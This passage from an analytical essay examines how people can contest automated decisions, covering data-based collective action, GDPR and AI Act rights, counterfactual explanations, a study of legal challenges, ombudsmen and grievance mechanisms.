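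An example shows why the number of people who act matters. Suppose a platform has 100 drivers and offers them €6 for a certain trip. It raises the fare only if fewer than 80 percent of them accept, and at present 90 percent do. If one driver starts refusing every such trip, the expected acceptance rate falls to 89.1 percent and the fare stays at €6. If twelve drivers do so, it falls to 79.2 percent and the fare goes up for everyone. The free-rider problem then returns, because the twelve have given up some income for a rise that the other 88 get for nothing.

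If the platform sets pay separately for each driver, it can also respond in a way the water company could not, by offering more to the twelve who refuse and still paying the others €6. The twelve then lose their reason to act together. After the drivers' success with the apps, ride-hailing companies kept using algorithms to set pay in ways that DeVrio and colleagues call wage discrimination.

The tactic suits workers and users, whose behaviour gives the system new data every day, much better than it suits claimants. A benefits office may take its data from employers, banks and other agencies. Claimants cannot act together to change those records, and giving the office false information could be a crime. Even where people can change the data, doing so will not alter a model that the operator trained once and never updates, although what they enter may still affect its output.

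The drivers' action also fits the threat-to-leave view at least as well as the rival view, because drivers who turn off the app together are briefly leaving. A claimants' group would be better evidence for the critic, because its members cannot all stop claiming, even for a short time.

### How to tell which view is right

The two views make opposite predictions about an exit that few people can afford. If influence comes from the threat to leave, adding such an exit should do no harm, because the few who can use it gain some leverage and the rest are no worse off. If the critic's curve is right, the institution should become less responsive, because some of the people who would have organised can leave instead.

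An agency could test this by offering a slow human alternative to its model in some offices a year earlier than in others. Researchers would have to compare how often the offices made wrong decisions and whether they changed their rules. Counting complaints would not work, because people complain less both when a service improves and when they give up.

A second test would make it easier for people to organise while still giving them no way to leave. In some districts, the agency could tell people that a model had flagged them, explain why, and put them in touch with a claimants' association. If a dozen joint complaints then led the office to correct its rule, with no prospect of a lawsuit, bad publicity or lost votes, the information in the complaints must have been enough. If the office changed nothing until the group was large enough to worry a minister, Clark and colleagues would be right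 about why institutions give way, though the critic could still be right about how the group formed.

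## The view that each person needs a right to contest

A claimant who can neither threaten to leave nor find others in her position has little power to press her case. Supporters of a right to contest think being right should be enough to get her case corrected.

The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right modelled on due process, the principle that an authority must treat people fairly when it takes something from them. On this view, a person subject to an automated decision has a right to reasons, a hearing before somebody who can change the decision, and a correction if it was wrong. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli argued in 2019 that people need more than transparency to challenge a system.

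A reason, a hearing and a correction are each of little use without the others. Pepita Ceelie had a hearing of sorts, but did not know about the score that had led to it. Telangana's officials gave Bismillah Bee a reason and admitted an error, but did not provide a food card.

Due process traditionally binds governments. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives reasons for holding private lenders, landlords and employers to similar duties. People have few alternatives to these organisations, and American law already requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Challenges also expose faults that an organisation would otherwise miss.

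Nobody can cross-examine a model as they could an official, but anyone with access can run it again with one detail changed and see whether the result changes. An official asked whether the same change would have altered her own decision could only guess.

In Clark and colleagues' game, a right to contest would act as a penalty for ignoring a complaint, but only to the extent that someone enforces the right.

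### What the law grants now

The closest thing to a general right to contest is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for it to apply: an organisation has made a decision about someone, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly serious way, as refusing a benefit or an online loan does. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

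When a decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, she can give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights vary from country to country.

The word "solely" excludes many people. Rotterdam maintained that human consultants made the final decisions about benefits. European data protection authorities do not accept a token review as human involvement. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Ceelie would have had to argue that the choice to investigate her was also an automated decision.

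Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify who hears a challenge, by when, or what the person has to show. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) quotes Kaminski and Urban, who call the right "barely articulated". Britain loosened its version on 5 February 2026 and now allows significant automated decisions as long as there are safeguards, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records.

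The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation and a right to complain. Under Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, an affected person can get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions an operator bases on a high-risk system's output, so an operator cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the decision. But Article 86 does not entitle anyone to have the decision changed.

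It is also unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amended exceptions listed in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not include the chapter containing Article 86. But a law published that July postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties attached to such systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules and duties will apply to systems used in areas such as employment, policing and essential services from 2 December 2027. An operator could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An affected person could reply that legislators postponed the operators' duties but not her right.

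Article 85 lets anyone who believes that somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to decide the person's case. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), these authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Several countries had not set one up that summer. While the high-risk duties are on hold, operators also have fewer rules to break.

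Couriers and drivers have the most complete right on paper. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 entitles them to an explanation of decisions that an automated system makes or supports, so the right isn't limited to decisions that are "solely" automated. They can demand written reasons when a platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them, and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. In some cases it must also change the system or stop using it. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so a courier's position depends on whether her country has done so.

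Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on Colorado's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026. Thornhill points out that a job applicant told only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check. If she learns that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve, she can dispute the record or the way the employer applied the requirement. The comment also asks for reviewers with the authority to change the decision, and for records of what they considered. Colorado was still writing its rules and had not adopted these proposals.

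### When an explanation helps

Most of these laws promise an explanation, but people want explanations for different purposes. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was too low, and that she would have got it if she earned €5,000 more. The lender has offered her recourse, which is a way to get a different result next time. Contesting the refusal means showing that it was wrong given the income she has now.

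A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as "with €5,000 more you would have got the loan". These explanations are easy to produce and understand, and many researchers hoped they would serve for both recourse and contestation. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) tested that hope against several kinds of error. They asked whether an explanation would show a serious enough possibility of error to make the organisation reconsider its decision, which is easier than showing that it must reverse the decision.

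Counterfactual explanations help most with discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to justify demanding a review. Employers turned down Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. Knowing that a better score would have got him an interview would have helped, but he also had to connect the score to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work. He could prove this with reports from earlier jobs, which another applicant with the same score and explanation might not have.

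The applicant also has to receive the right counterfactual. Many can be true at once, so a company that chooses which to disclose can tell a rejected applicant that a doctorate would have changed the decision and omit that being of a different race would have changed it too. Checking race and sex separately may not be enough, because a model's answer might change only when both change. Three yes-or-no traits give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

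Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding plain mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because, according to outdated records, her debts are too high for her income. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio and she knew that the ratio was already low enough. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the records and ask whether they are right.

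Freiesleben and colleagues set a higher bar, asking what would justify reversing a decision. They trained a model on a well-known set of German credit data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Asking for 38 more would have got him the money. (The model was poor. It was right about 68 percent of applicants, while approving everybody would have been right for about 70 percent.)

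If the two applications deserve the same answer, this result proves only that the model got one of them wrong. It doesn't prove that the refusal was absurd, because the refusal may have been correct and the approval at 1,382 the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues show that other common explanation methods have the same weakness, even when the person's intuition about what should matter is sound. These methods reveal an error somewhere near her case, but most models make errors somewhere. Under Huang and Grote's lower standard, the odd result might still be enough to get somebody to look at the file.

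Freiesleben and colleagues think that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The simplest shows that the model used a wrong fact about the person, such as Syed Ali's supposed car in Telangana, and that correcting it would change the model's answer. People can also bring evidence that the model never considered, such as Ceelie's birthday or dated drafts of an essay from a student accused of cheating.

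The remaining kind comes from how developers build models. Many choices in training are arbitrary, so a lender could have ended up with any of many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose it trains 100 of them, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. If she deserves the loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

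If 70 of 100 models refuse someone and 30 accept her, luck played a part in her refusal, which is a good reason for a person to review it. This doesn't mean the refusal is 30 percent likely to be wrong, since the 70 models that refuse her may all be right.

All this assumes that the organisation wants to decide correctly by its own standards, as a bank does if it wants to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues leave to later research the cases where an organisation does not want this, as perhaps in Telangana.

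### Where challenges fail

Stewart divides the obstacles into five. A person has to get past all of them to win.

| What is missing | Example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | An employer rejects an application without saying why | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | A lender says "insufficient credit history", and the applicant cannot check it | Access to the data, to similar cases or to tests of the system |
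| A forum | A platform tells a user when it removed a post but offers no appeal | A route of appeal |
| Standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published criteria and past decisions to follow |
| A remedy | A credit bureau admits a mistake and leaves the record as it was | A duty to put it right |

Stewart argues that lawmakers and researchers have focused mostly on missing reasons and underestimated the importance of missing evidence. Stewart supports this with a collection of 168 legal and regulatory challenges to automated systems from 2012 to 2025, in areas including jobs, housing, credit, policing and benefits. A challenge counts as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator.

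Of the 168 cases, 120 had ended. Challengers who had access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and those without it won 1 of 11. Those with evidence won between 92 and 94 percent of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

The only success without evidence was in California. The state had locked large numbers of people out of unemployment benefits, and it reversed the lockouts in 2021 after public anger and pressure from legislators.

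Stewart says these figures cannot show that evidence wins cases. Lawyers turn down claims they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and people who get evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case. For example, suppose 100 strong claims will win with or without evidence and 100 weak ones will lose either way. If judges order disclosure in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, people with evidence will win 90 percent of the time and people without it 10 percent, even though the evidence changed no outcomes.

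The coding adds to the problem. Stewart classified all the cases, and nobody else checked the classifications independently. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, 47 went into the same evidence category. In borderline cases, challengers counted as having partial access if they could make a specific claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they could say only that it was biased. The access categories therefore partly measure how good the challenger's case was.

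The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Some of its tables show 13 finished cases without evidence, but its full list shows 14. The list also shows no evidence for three losing cases that the text describes as having it. Every version has only one success without evidence, so the contrast between cases with and without evidence remains, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Not many of the winners were ordinary individuals. Government agencies brought 34 of the finished cases and had evidence in all of them. For example, the American agency that enforces employment law obtained $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup by comparing how its hiring software treated applicants of different ages. People who had a private lawyer or no lawyer won 17 of the 23 cases in which they had evidence and 1 of the 9 in which they had none.

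The six cases that plaintiffs lost despite having access to evidence were all against online platforms, such as *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*. Stewart codes all six as having full access to evidence and attributes the losses to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That coding looks generous, since courts dismissed *Gonzalez* and *Force* before plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal documents. But the cases illustrate that evidence doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the claim.

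### Asking the system again

Stewart would remedy missing evidence with a right to query the system. Anyone who suffers a bad decision in which a model played a material part would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version. They could submit up to 50 altered copies of their application and see how the score changed, without seeing the model's code or training data. The organisation would have to keep the version of the model used in the decision. If it had not, the presumption would be in the applicant's favour.

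Consider a loan applicant whom a lender refuses because the model ranks her at the 52nd percentile and the lender approves people from the 60th upwards. She tries five changes, with these invented results:

| What she changes | New percentile | What it tells her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives her income as €31,200 a year instead of €15 an hour for 40 hours a week | 61 | The same income in another form gets her the loan, so she can appeal |
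| Uses another common spelling of her name | 58 | Still a refusal, but close enough to the line to appeal |
| Removes a debt that she has already repaid | 66 | Her record is wrong, and the error cost her the loan |
| Adds €5,000 to her income | 63 | How to get a loan next time |
| Asks for €40 more | 61 | The model is wrong somewhere, perhaps not about her |

Under Stewart's proposal, she could appeal if a change that should not matter moved her across the line between refusal and approval, or moved her by more than 15 percentile points. For people within 10 points of the line, a move of more than 5 points would be enough, so the new spelling of her name counts. She could also appeal if at least three changes all pointed to a known kind of discrimination, such as lower scores for signs of age.

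None of these results would get her the loan automatically. The lender would have to justify the difference, and might argue that people on hourly pay lose their income more often. Somebody would then have to decide whether the two descriptions of her income are equivalent. Her argument about the repaid debt is much simpler, because once she proves she repaid it, the lender can reject her claim only by going against its own model.

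Huang and Grote independently make a similar proposal. They want people to be able to put their own questions to a model several times, so that the organisation cannot choose which counterfactuals they see. They doubt that most people would know what to ask, and compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her own life except which part is causing the pain. They therefore suggest case workers who know the model and earlier disputes. Stewart proposes a standard set of 10 to 15 automatic tests and publicly funded help, but accepts that many people would still need a professional.

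Organisations could also program a system to behave well when it recognises a test, as some carmakers did with emissions, so Stewart would have regulators run unannounced checks. People suspected of fraud would have to query the system through a licensed representative, because they might learn how to avoid detection if they queried it directly. This restriction would apply to most of the welfare claimants in Rotterdam.

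The thresholds may also let almost everyone appeal. Stewart estimates that about 8 percent of altered applications would trigger a review with a limit of 20 percentile points, and about 40 percent with a limit of 10. At 8 percent, someone who ran ten unrelated tests would have a 57 percent chance of triggering at least one review. The proposed limit is 15 points, so the chance would be higher. This might be tolerable if few people ran the tests, but otherwise the lender would need a large staff of reviewers, whose ability to judge a model's output is in doubt.

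Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR can already be read as giving people in Europe this kind of access, because it entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of a decision. The Court of Justice has not gone that far. Its February 2025 ruling requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, but not to let people test the model.

### One person's case and everybody's rule

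The main objection to all these rights is that they leave the system unchanged. The loan applicant gets the repaid debt removed from her record and perhaps receives her loan, but the model still marks down other people who are paid by the hour. Stewart concedes that the right to query deals with individual decisions and cannot cure harms built into a system.

Supporters reply that one person's case can change the rule for everyone. Before the SCHUFA ruling, a credit bureau could say that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. Now the bureau itself may have to meet the conditions of Article 22. Since the February 2025 ruling, companies can no longer refuse an explanation just by calling it a trade secret, and must put that claim to a court or regulator. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information it owed. Regulators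 can use the same rights on a larger scale, and one fined Uber €825 million on the basis of Article 22.

These European rulings changed what companies must disclose and which companies the law covers, but they do not show that anyone's credit score became more accurate. *Louis v. SafeRent*, an American case about a company that scores prospective tenants, comes closer to institutional change. According to Stewart's list of cases, SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.275 million and modified its system. But the case was a class action, which the plaintiffs brought on behalf of many other tenants as well as themselves.

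A person who sues alone may never get a ruling, because the institution can pay her to drop the case. Suppose again that a rule wrongly takes 1 from each of 100 people, and that one of them is certain to win a judgment forcing the institution to repay them all. The institution would rather pay her anything up to 100 to drop the case. She could receive 50 while the other 99 get nothing and the rule stays. To change the rule, she has to want the judgment more than the money, or have the backing of a union or campaign group that does.

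## The view that an independent ombudsman should investigate

An ombudsman who is free to continue without the claimant can still investigate after an institution has paid her to drop her lawsuit. Supporters of ombudsmen think this independence suits people who have no lawyer and cannot leave the system. The worry is that an institution can ignore an ombudsman's recommendations, which are seldom binding, as easily as it ignored the complaint.

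### How an ombudsman works

*The Impact of Ombudsman Investigations on Public Administration* (Siemiatycki, Noack et al., 2015) describes the classical model, in which a legislature appoints an ombudsman to supervise how the government treats people, and the office then works separately from the legislature. Complaining is normally free and doesn't require a lawyer, but people usually have to complain to the institution first.

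*The response from Scottish health boards to complaint investigations* (McBurnie, Williams and Coulter-Smith, 2023) describes what happens next in Scotland. The ombudsman's staff first check whether the law allows them to take the case and whether an investigation would do any good. It might not if a hospital has already done everything it reasonably could. If they investigate, they uphold the complaint fully, partly or not at all, and they usually recommend changes when they uphold it. In 2020–21 they investigated 284 complaints, nearly three quarters of them about health care. They upheld 63 percent and made 511 recommendations.

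Investigators can ask for files that the complainant has never seen. In one case in the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, a man asked the European Commission in July 2025 for documents about a university's expenses in an EU-funded cancer project. The Commission refused, then failed to answer when he asked it to reconsider. In October he went to the Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions and whose staff inspected the documents. The Commission gave him access to much of the material in May 2026.

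The ombudsman also reports to parliament, whose members can question the officials responsible. According to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman*, the institution under inquiry settled the matter in 61.1 percent of the inquiries that ended in 2024, and the office found maladministration in only 8 percent. Much of what an ombudsman achieves therefore comes before any formal finding.

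Some ombudsmen can open an inquiry without a complaint. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did this on 3 December 2026, according to her office's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (2026). The Scottish ombudsman does not have this power. The power matters for AI systems because people like Pepita Ceelie did not know that a model had flagged them, so they could not have complained about it.

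### What one investigator can see

An ombudsman with access to files can get the kind of evidence that nearly all the successful challengers in Stewart's collection had. A claimants' group would struggle to gather enough results to show that a fraud model treats women and men differently, but an ombudsman can ask the agency for the figures it already has.

An ombudsman can also connect cases that look unrelated to everyone else. Suppose 40 people in different towns complain that an agency counted a loan from a relative as income. Each claimant and caseworker knows about only one case, but the ombudsman has all 40 complaints and can ask how many other people the agency has treated the same way.

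Complaints can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. If 30 of the 40 letters came from women, that would look like bias if half of all claimants were women, but not if three quarters were. The ombudsman needs the agency's records to find out which is true, and even then the comparison assumes that women and men are equally likely to complain.

An ombudsman's investigation of a single case can change how an institution treats other people. In 2010 Toronto's ombudsman investigated how the city had treated a resident with dementia, and found that officials needed to deal better with people who had mental or cognitive difficulties. The city then created a new framework for serving them, according to Siemiatycki and colleagues. A court might have given the resident a remedy without changing how the city treated anyone else.

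However, Carney and colleagues, whom McBurnie and colleagues cite, warn that an ombudsman who concentrates on resolving individual complaints may become less able to improve the system. Ombudsman offices are also small. The European Ombudsman has 75 staff and an annual budget of €15.5 million, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. Most public ombudsmen have no authority over private companies, so a courier or a rejected job applicant may have to complain elsewhere.

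### Persuading institutions or ordering them

An ombudsman who cannot give orders may still get lasting changes by working with the institution. Hertogh found this in a 2001 study of the Netherlands, which McBurnie and colleagues summarise. The courts used coercive control, forcing agencies to comply, while the National Ombudsman mostly used cooperative control. Ombudsman staff discussed the case with the agency during the investigation and, if they upheld the complaint, discussed the recommendations too. Agency staff liked this because they could make sure the recommendations were practical.

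Hertogh divides an agency's response to a decision into three steps. Staff find out what the decision says, work out what it would mean for them, and choose how to react. Change can fail at each step because the decision is unclear, it conflicts with policies the agency is attached to, or staff become defensive.

McBurnie and colleagues used these ideas to study Scotland's health boards, which run its public hospitals and other health services. In November 2017 they interviewed 22 people at three boards, from front-line staff to board members, and seven people at the ombudsman's office. The staff they interviewed described problems at all three of Hertogh's steps:

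| Step | What can block change | What health board staff described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the decision | It is unclear | Six people independently called some recommendations "woolly" |
| Working out what it means | It conflicts with current policy or practice | A recommendation to change care that a regional team was already providing |
| Deciding how to react | Staff become defensive | Clinicians who disagreed with the published findings, which made it hard to carry out the remedy |

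The ombudsman's staff wanted a cooperative relationship, but most of the people at the boards didn't think they had one. They heard little during an investigation and felt unable to phone to ask what a recommendation meant. One said that when her board challenged a decision, the ombudsman "chastised us for challenging it".

McBurnie and colleagues concluded that the boards complied mainly out of capitulation, which means doing what an overseer wants without necessarily understanding it or agreeing. Their interviewees said most of the resulting changes were small. The relationship was mostly coercive, although the ombudsman could not legally force a board to do anything. Hertogh's contrast therefore seems to depend as much on how an overseer behaves as on its legal powers.

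People whose work an ombudsman has criticised have reasons to resent the office. Few of those interviewed were doctors, and the study did not measure whether patients received better care. But one of its more worrying findings came from a member of the ombudsman's own staff, who said that they had been making "the same recommendation to the same body about the same thing". Partly for this reason, the office had recently started asking boards to devise their own remedies.

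Other officials have been more positive. Siemiatycki and colleagues interviewed 33 senior public servants in Toronto, and a large majority said the ombudsman had improved the city's administration. A minority complained about extra work, harm to morale and the tone of the reports. The university researchers did the interviews, but they wrote the study with Toronto's ombudsman, Fiona Crean, and two of her staff. The interviews also covered only senior officials, who may see the new policy without having to carry it out.

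Gill, who has studied the Scottish ombudsman's effect on council housing departments, is more cautious. McBurnie and colleagues quote Gill's view that the evidence gives a "mixed picture of the influence that the ombudsman may have" on how services improve.

Capitulation might be less of a problem with an AI model than in a hospital. A change to how nurses record patients' pain only lasts if the nurses keep following it after the ombudsman has gone. If a benefits office removes marital status from its fraud model, the change applies to every later score, whatever the staff think. But staff who never accepted the reason may add another factor with much the same effect, or bring back marital status when they build the next model.

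### Why institutions follow advice they could ignore

An institution that gains from a mistake may not correct it without some penalty. An ombudsman who cannot give orders can still impose a penalty by using the report to parliament to criticise institutions that refuse a recommendation, while sparing those that accept it.

There is some evidence that politics matters more than the investigation itself. *The impact of supreme audit institutions and ombudsmen* (van Acker and Bouckaert, 2019) examined 14 cases in Belgium and the Netherlands to find out why public bodies carried out recommendations. Trust between the investigators and the public body, whether the body considered the investigators experts, whether they held a final meeting, and what the media and parliament did all mattered less than earlier research had suggested. Political factors, such as coalition agreements and politicians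 trying to save face, explained much more.

This counts against the idea that a cooperative investigation is enough. However, only four of the 14 cases involved ombudsmen. All four were Belgian and concerned prisoners' rights, tax collection, public transport and housing. The other ten, including all six Dutch cases, involved audit offices, so the study did not test Hertogh's account of the Dutch ombudsman.

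The two political factors also mean different things for a complainant. A minister who acts to avoid embarrassment might have done nothing without public scrutiny. But if a coalition agreement already promised the reform, the government might have carried it out anyway. The ombudsman's recommendation would count as implemented in both cases.

### Accepting a recommendation and carrying it out

Australia has some of the clearest figures on what institutions do after accepting an ombudsman's recommendations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman oversees the federal government and investigated Robodebt in 2017, while the scheme was still running. Between July 2021 and October 2024, the office published 15 investigation reports containing 88 recommendations and suggestions. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman releases timely report into his Office’s assessment of agency action* (2024),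 agencies accepted 92 percent of these. But the office judged that agencies had fully or partly implemented only 29 percent of the recommendations it monitored in that period.

The ombudsman explained that agencies "can be a little slow". The office planned to publish its findings every year from then on. Following the same recommendations for longer would show whether the agencies were slow or had never intended to act.

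The Queensland Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Recommendations to Councils Report* (2012) found that councils in the state had implemented 92 percent of recommendations. The federal acceptance rate was also 92 percent, but implementing a recommendation is much harder than accepting it. At first sight, Queensland's councils did three times as well as the federal agencies at implementing recommendations.

Timing could explain much of the gap. The Queensland recommendations came from investigation reports of July 2007 to June 2010, so even the newest were about two years old when the ombudsman published the result. The federal figure covers a period that ended less than two months before publication, so some of the recommendations may have been recent.

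Suppose an ombudsman makes 20 recommendations a year for four years, and agencies carry out every one exactly two years later. At the end of the fourth year they have carried out the 40 from the first two years, or 50 percent of the 80. Two years later the figure is 100 percent, although no agency has become more willing to change.

McBurnie and colleagues report that Scottish health bodies completed 49 percent of recommendations by the ombudsman's original deadline and 91 percent within three months after it.

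The recommendations also differ in how hard they are to carry out. An agency can apologise in an afternoon, while replacing a scoring model may take years and need money from the legislature. A council that makes nine recommended apologies and ignores one recommendation to change its rules has a 90 percent implementation rate, even though everyone else is still subject to the old rules.

It can be hard to tell whether an institution has kept a promise. The European Ombudsman records that, after an inquiry into how the European Commission prepares urgent legislation, the Commission agreed to "reflect on defining" what counts as urgent. It would be difficult to prove that the Commission had failed to do this. It also agreed to publish its reasons whenever it departs from its usual rules, and anyone can check whether it has published them.

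Implementation rates also leave out cases in which the ombudsman makes no recommendation. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman found that an EU office in Papua New Guinea had not properly justified rejecting a company's bid as too low. But the office had already awarded the contract to another bidder, so the Ombudsman made no recommendation on the bid and offered three suggestions for future cases.

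A better comparison would follow similar recommendations for the same length of time and count those that change a rule separately from those that help one person. Queensland's ombudsman partly measured what the changes achieved by asking the councils whether their administration had improved, though this meant the councils were judging their own work.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiries into AI

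Anjinho cannot investigate a Dutch city or a delivery company, because her office covers only EU institutions. But two inquiries she closed in autumn 2026 give an early idea of how an ombudsman can deal with AI.

In the first case, a company was denied an EU grant for innovative small businesses. In October 2025 it complained that the outside experts who assessed its proposal had handed the work to AI. EISMEA, the agency in charge, asked the experts, and some admitted using AI, but only for tasks that supported their assessment. The agency explained why this had not affected the result.

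Anjinho found that explanation reasonable and did not pursue the company's case. Instead, she opened an inquiry into the general rules on experts' use of AI. In a letter to the agency, Anjinho (2026) asked for its exchanges with the experts and its internal documents on how it had handled the company's concerns.

By the time European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry, the Commission had specified that experts may use outside AI tools only for ancillary tasks and must document what they do. She called this an improvement but saw a weakness in it, since the experts had to hand over the documentation only after somebody complained. An applicant who doesn't know that an expert used AI has little reason to complain. She therefore suggested that the Commission look for a way to collect the records from the start.

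The company did not get its grant, but later applicants have a clearer rule. The inquiry may have prompted the Commission to act, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The new rule depends on experts being honest about their use of AI, as the agency's review of the complaint did.

The second inquiry concerned rules that could affect many more people. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the Commission's request. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The committee drafting these standards therefore helps decide what a developer must do before selling a system that scores claimants or job applicants.

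Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 that the public could not see whom the committee's members represented or read its minutes. The group counted 143 members, of whom 55 percent represented companies or consultancies and 9 percent civil society (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that the Commission was not responsible for what the standards organisations wrote or how they wrote it.

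Anjinho thought this was hard to square with a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the Commission must monitor such work in detail. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the members and their employers. She promised not to pass on confidential material without the Commission's consent. The European Commission replied in February 2026:

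| What Anjinho asked | How the Commission answered |
| --- | --- |
| How does denying responsibility fit with the court's ruling? | It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final drafts, but said the technical content was up to the standards organisations |
| Does the public interest require publishing who the members represent and what they are working on? | It said it held no such documents, and that releasing preparatory material would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests |
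| How many members represent industry, civil society and other groups? | It had no official statistics, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts |
| Will it write its own specifications if the standards are poor? | It had no plans to, but would reconsider after assessing the finished standards |

The clearest result of the inquiry is the Commission's first answer, in which it now accepted in writing a duty to monitor the process. The Commission accepted this duty although it said that it had always acknowledged its power to review the standards and that the complaint had quoted its earlier statement incompletely.

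The third answer conflicts with the campaigners' count, in which companies and consultancies alone made up more than half. The two figures may cover different people or different dates. Publishing the members' affiliations, as the group had asked, would help resolve the discrepancy.

Anjinho wrote again in April 2026 that important questions about transparency remained, and asked for a meeting. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) contains her decision of 25 November. She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations to account and would review the standards properly before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make those organisations more open, and made a series of suggestions.

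After 16 months the campaigners had detailed answers on the public record, but not the published minutes and affiliations they had asked for. Anjinho could make suggestions only to the Commission. CEN and CENELEC, which hold the minutes, are private organisations outside her authority.

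## The view that organisations should answer through grievance mechanisms

Supporters of grievance mechanisms, which organisations set up or fund themselves, see them as the quickest way to correct a mistake, because a private company can at any time open files that an ombudsman usually cannot force it to open.

Suppose a delivery platform's software suspends a courier for faking a delivery because his phone recorded him at the wrong door. The platform has the location records, knows how the software uses them and can restore his account the same day. A court would first have to obtain the records, and the courier would lose income in the meantime. If nine other couriers report the same problem, the platform can change the software for everyone without waiting for a court order.

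A grievance mechanism can also address treatment that is unfair but legal, which a court usually cannot. A 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council mentions this advantage but adds that few non-state mechanisms were "fulfilling their envisaged role".

But the platform in the example wants its good couriers back, while an agency that saves money by refusing claims may not look for its mistakes.

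### The UN's eight criteria

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) call on companies to set up grievance mechanisms or take part in shared ones. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism. According to Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms*, the criteria came out of five pilot projects. One criterion is accessibility, which requires "adequate assistance for those who may face particular barriers to access" (reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 31*). The table applies the criteria to an operator that scores people with an AI model.

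| Criterion | What it could mean for the operator |
| --- | --- |
| Legitimate | The team that bought or built the model does not judge complaints about it |
| Accessible | Everyone the model scores learns that the procedure exists and can get help using it |
| Predictable | The operator publishes a time limit for each stage and a list of possible results |
| Equitable | Complainants can see the data and reasons they need to argue their case |
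| Transparent | The operator keeps complainants informed and publishes how many complaints it upheld |
| Rights-compatible | No settlement leaves a person with less than the law on discrimination gives her |
| A source of continuous learning | Repeated errors lead to a change in the model |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Claimants' or workers' groups help to design the procedure |

Most of these criteria describe a good procedure, and an operator could meet them while giving few people what they asked for. A task force that reviewed the World Bank's mechanisms in 2026 used an adapted list and added its own criterion, whether the mechanism helps to remedy the harm.

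### Thirty years of complaints to development banks

The World Bank lends to governments, and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which belongs to the same group, invests in private companies. People who lose their land to a dam that one of them financed did not choose the lender, and often cannot sue it because international institutions have broad legal immunity.

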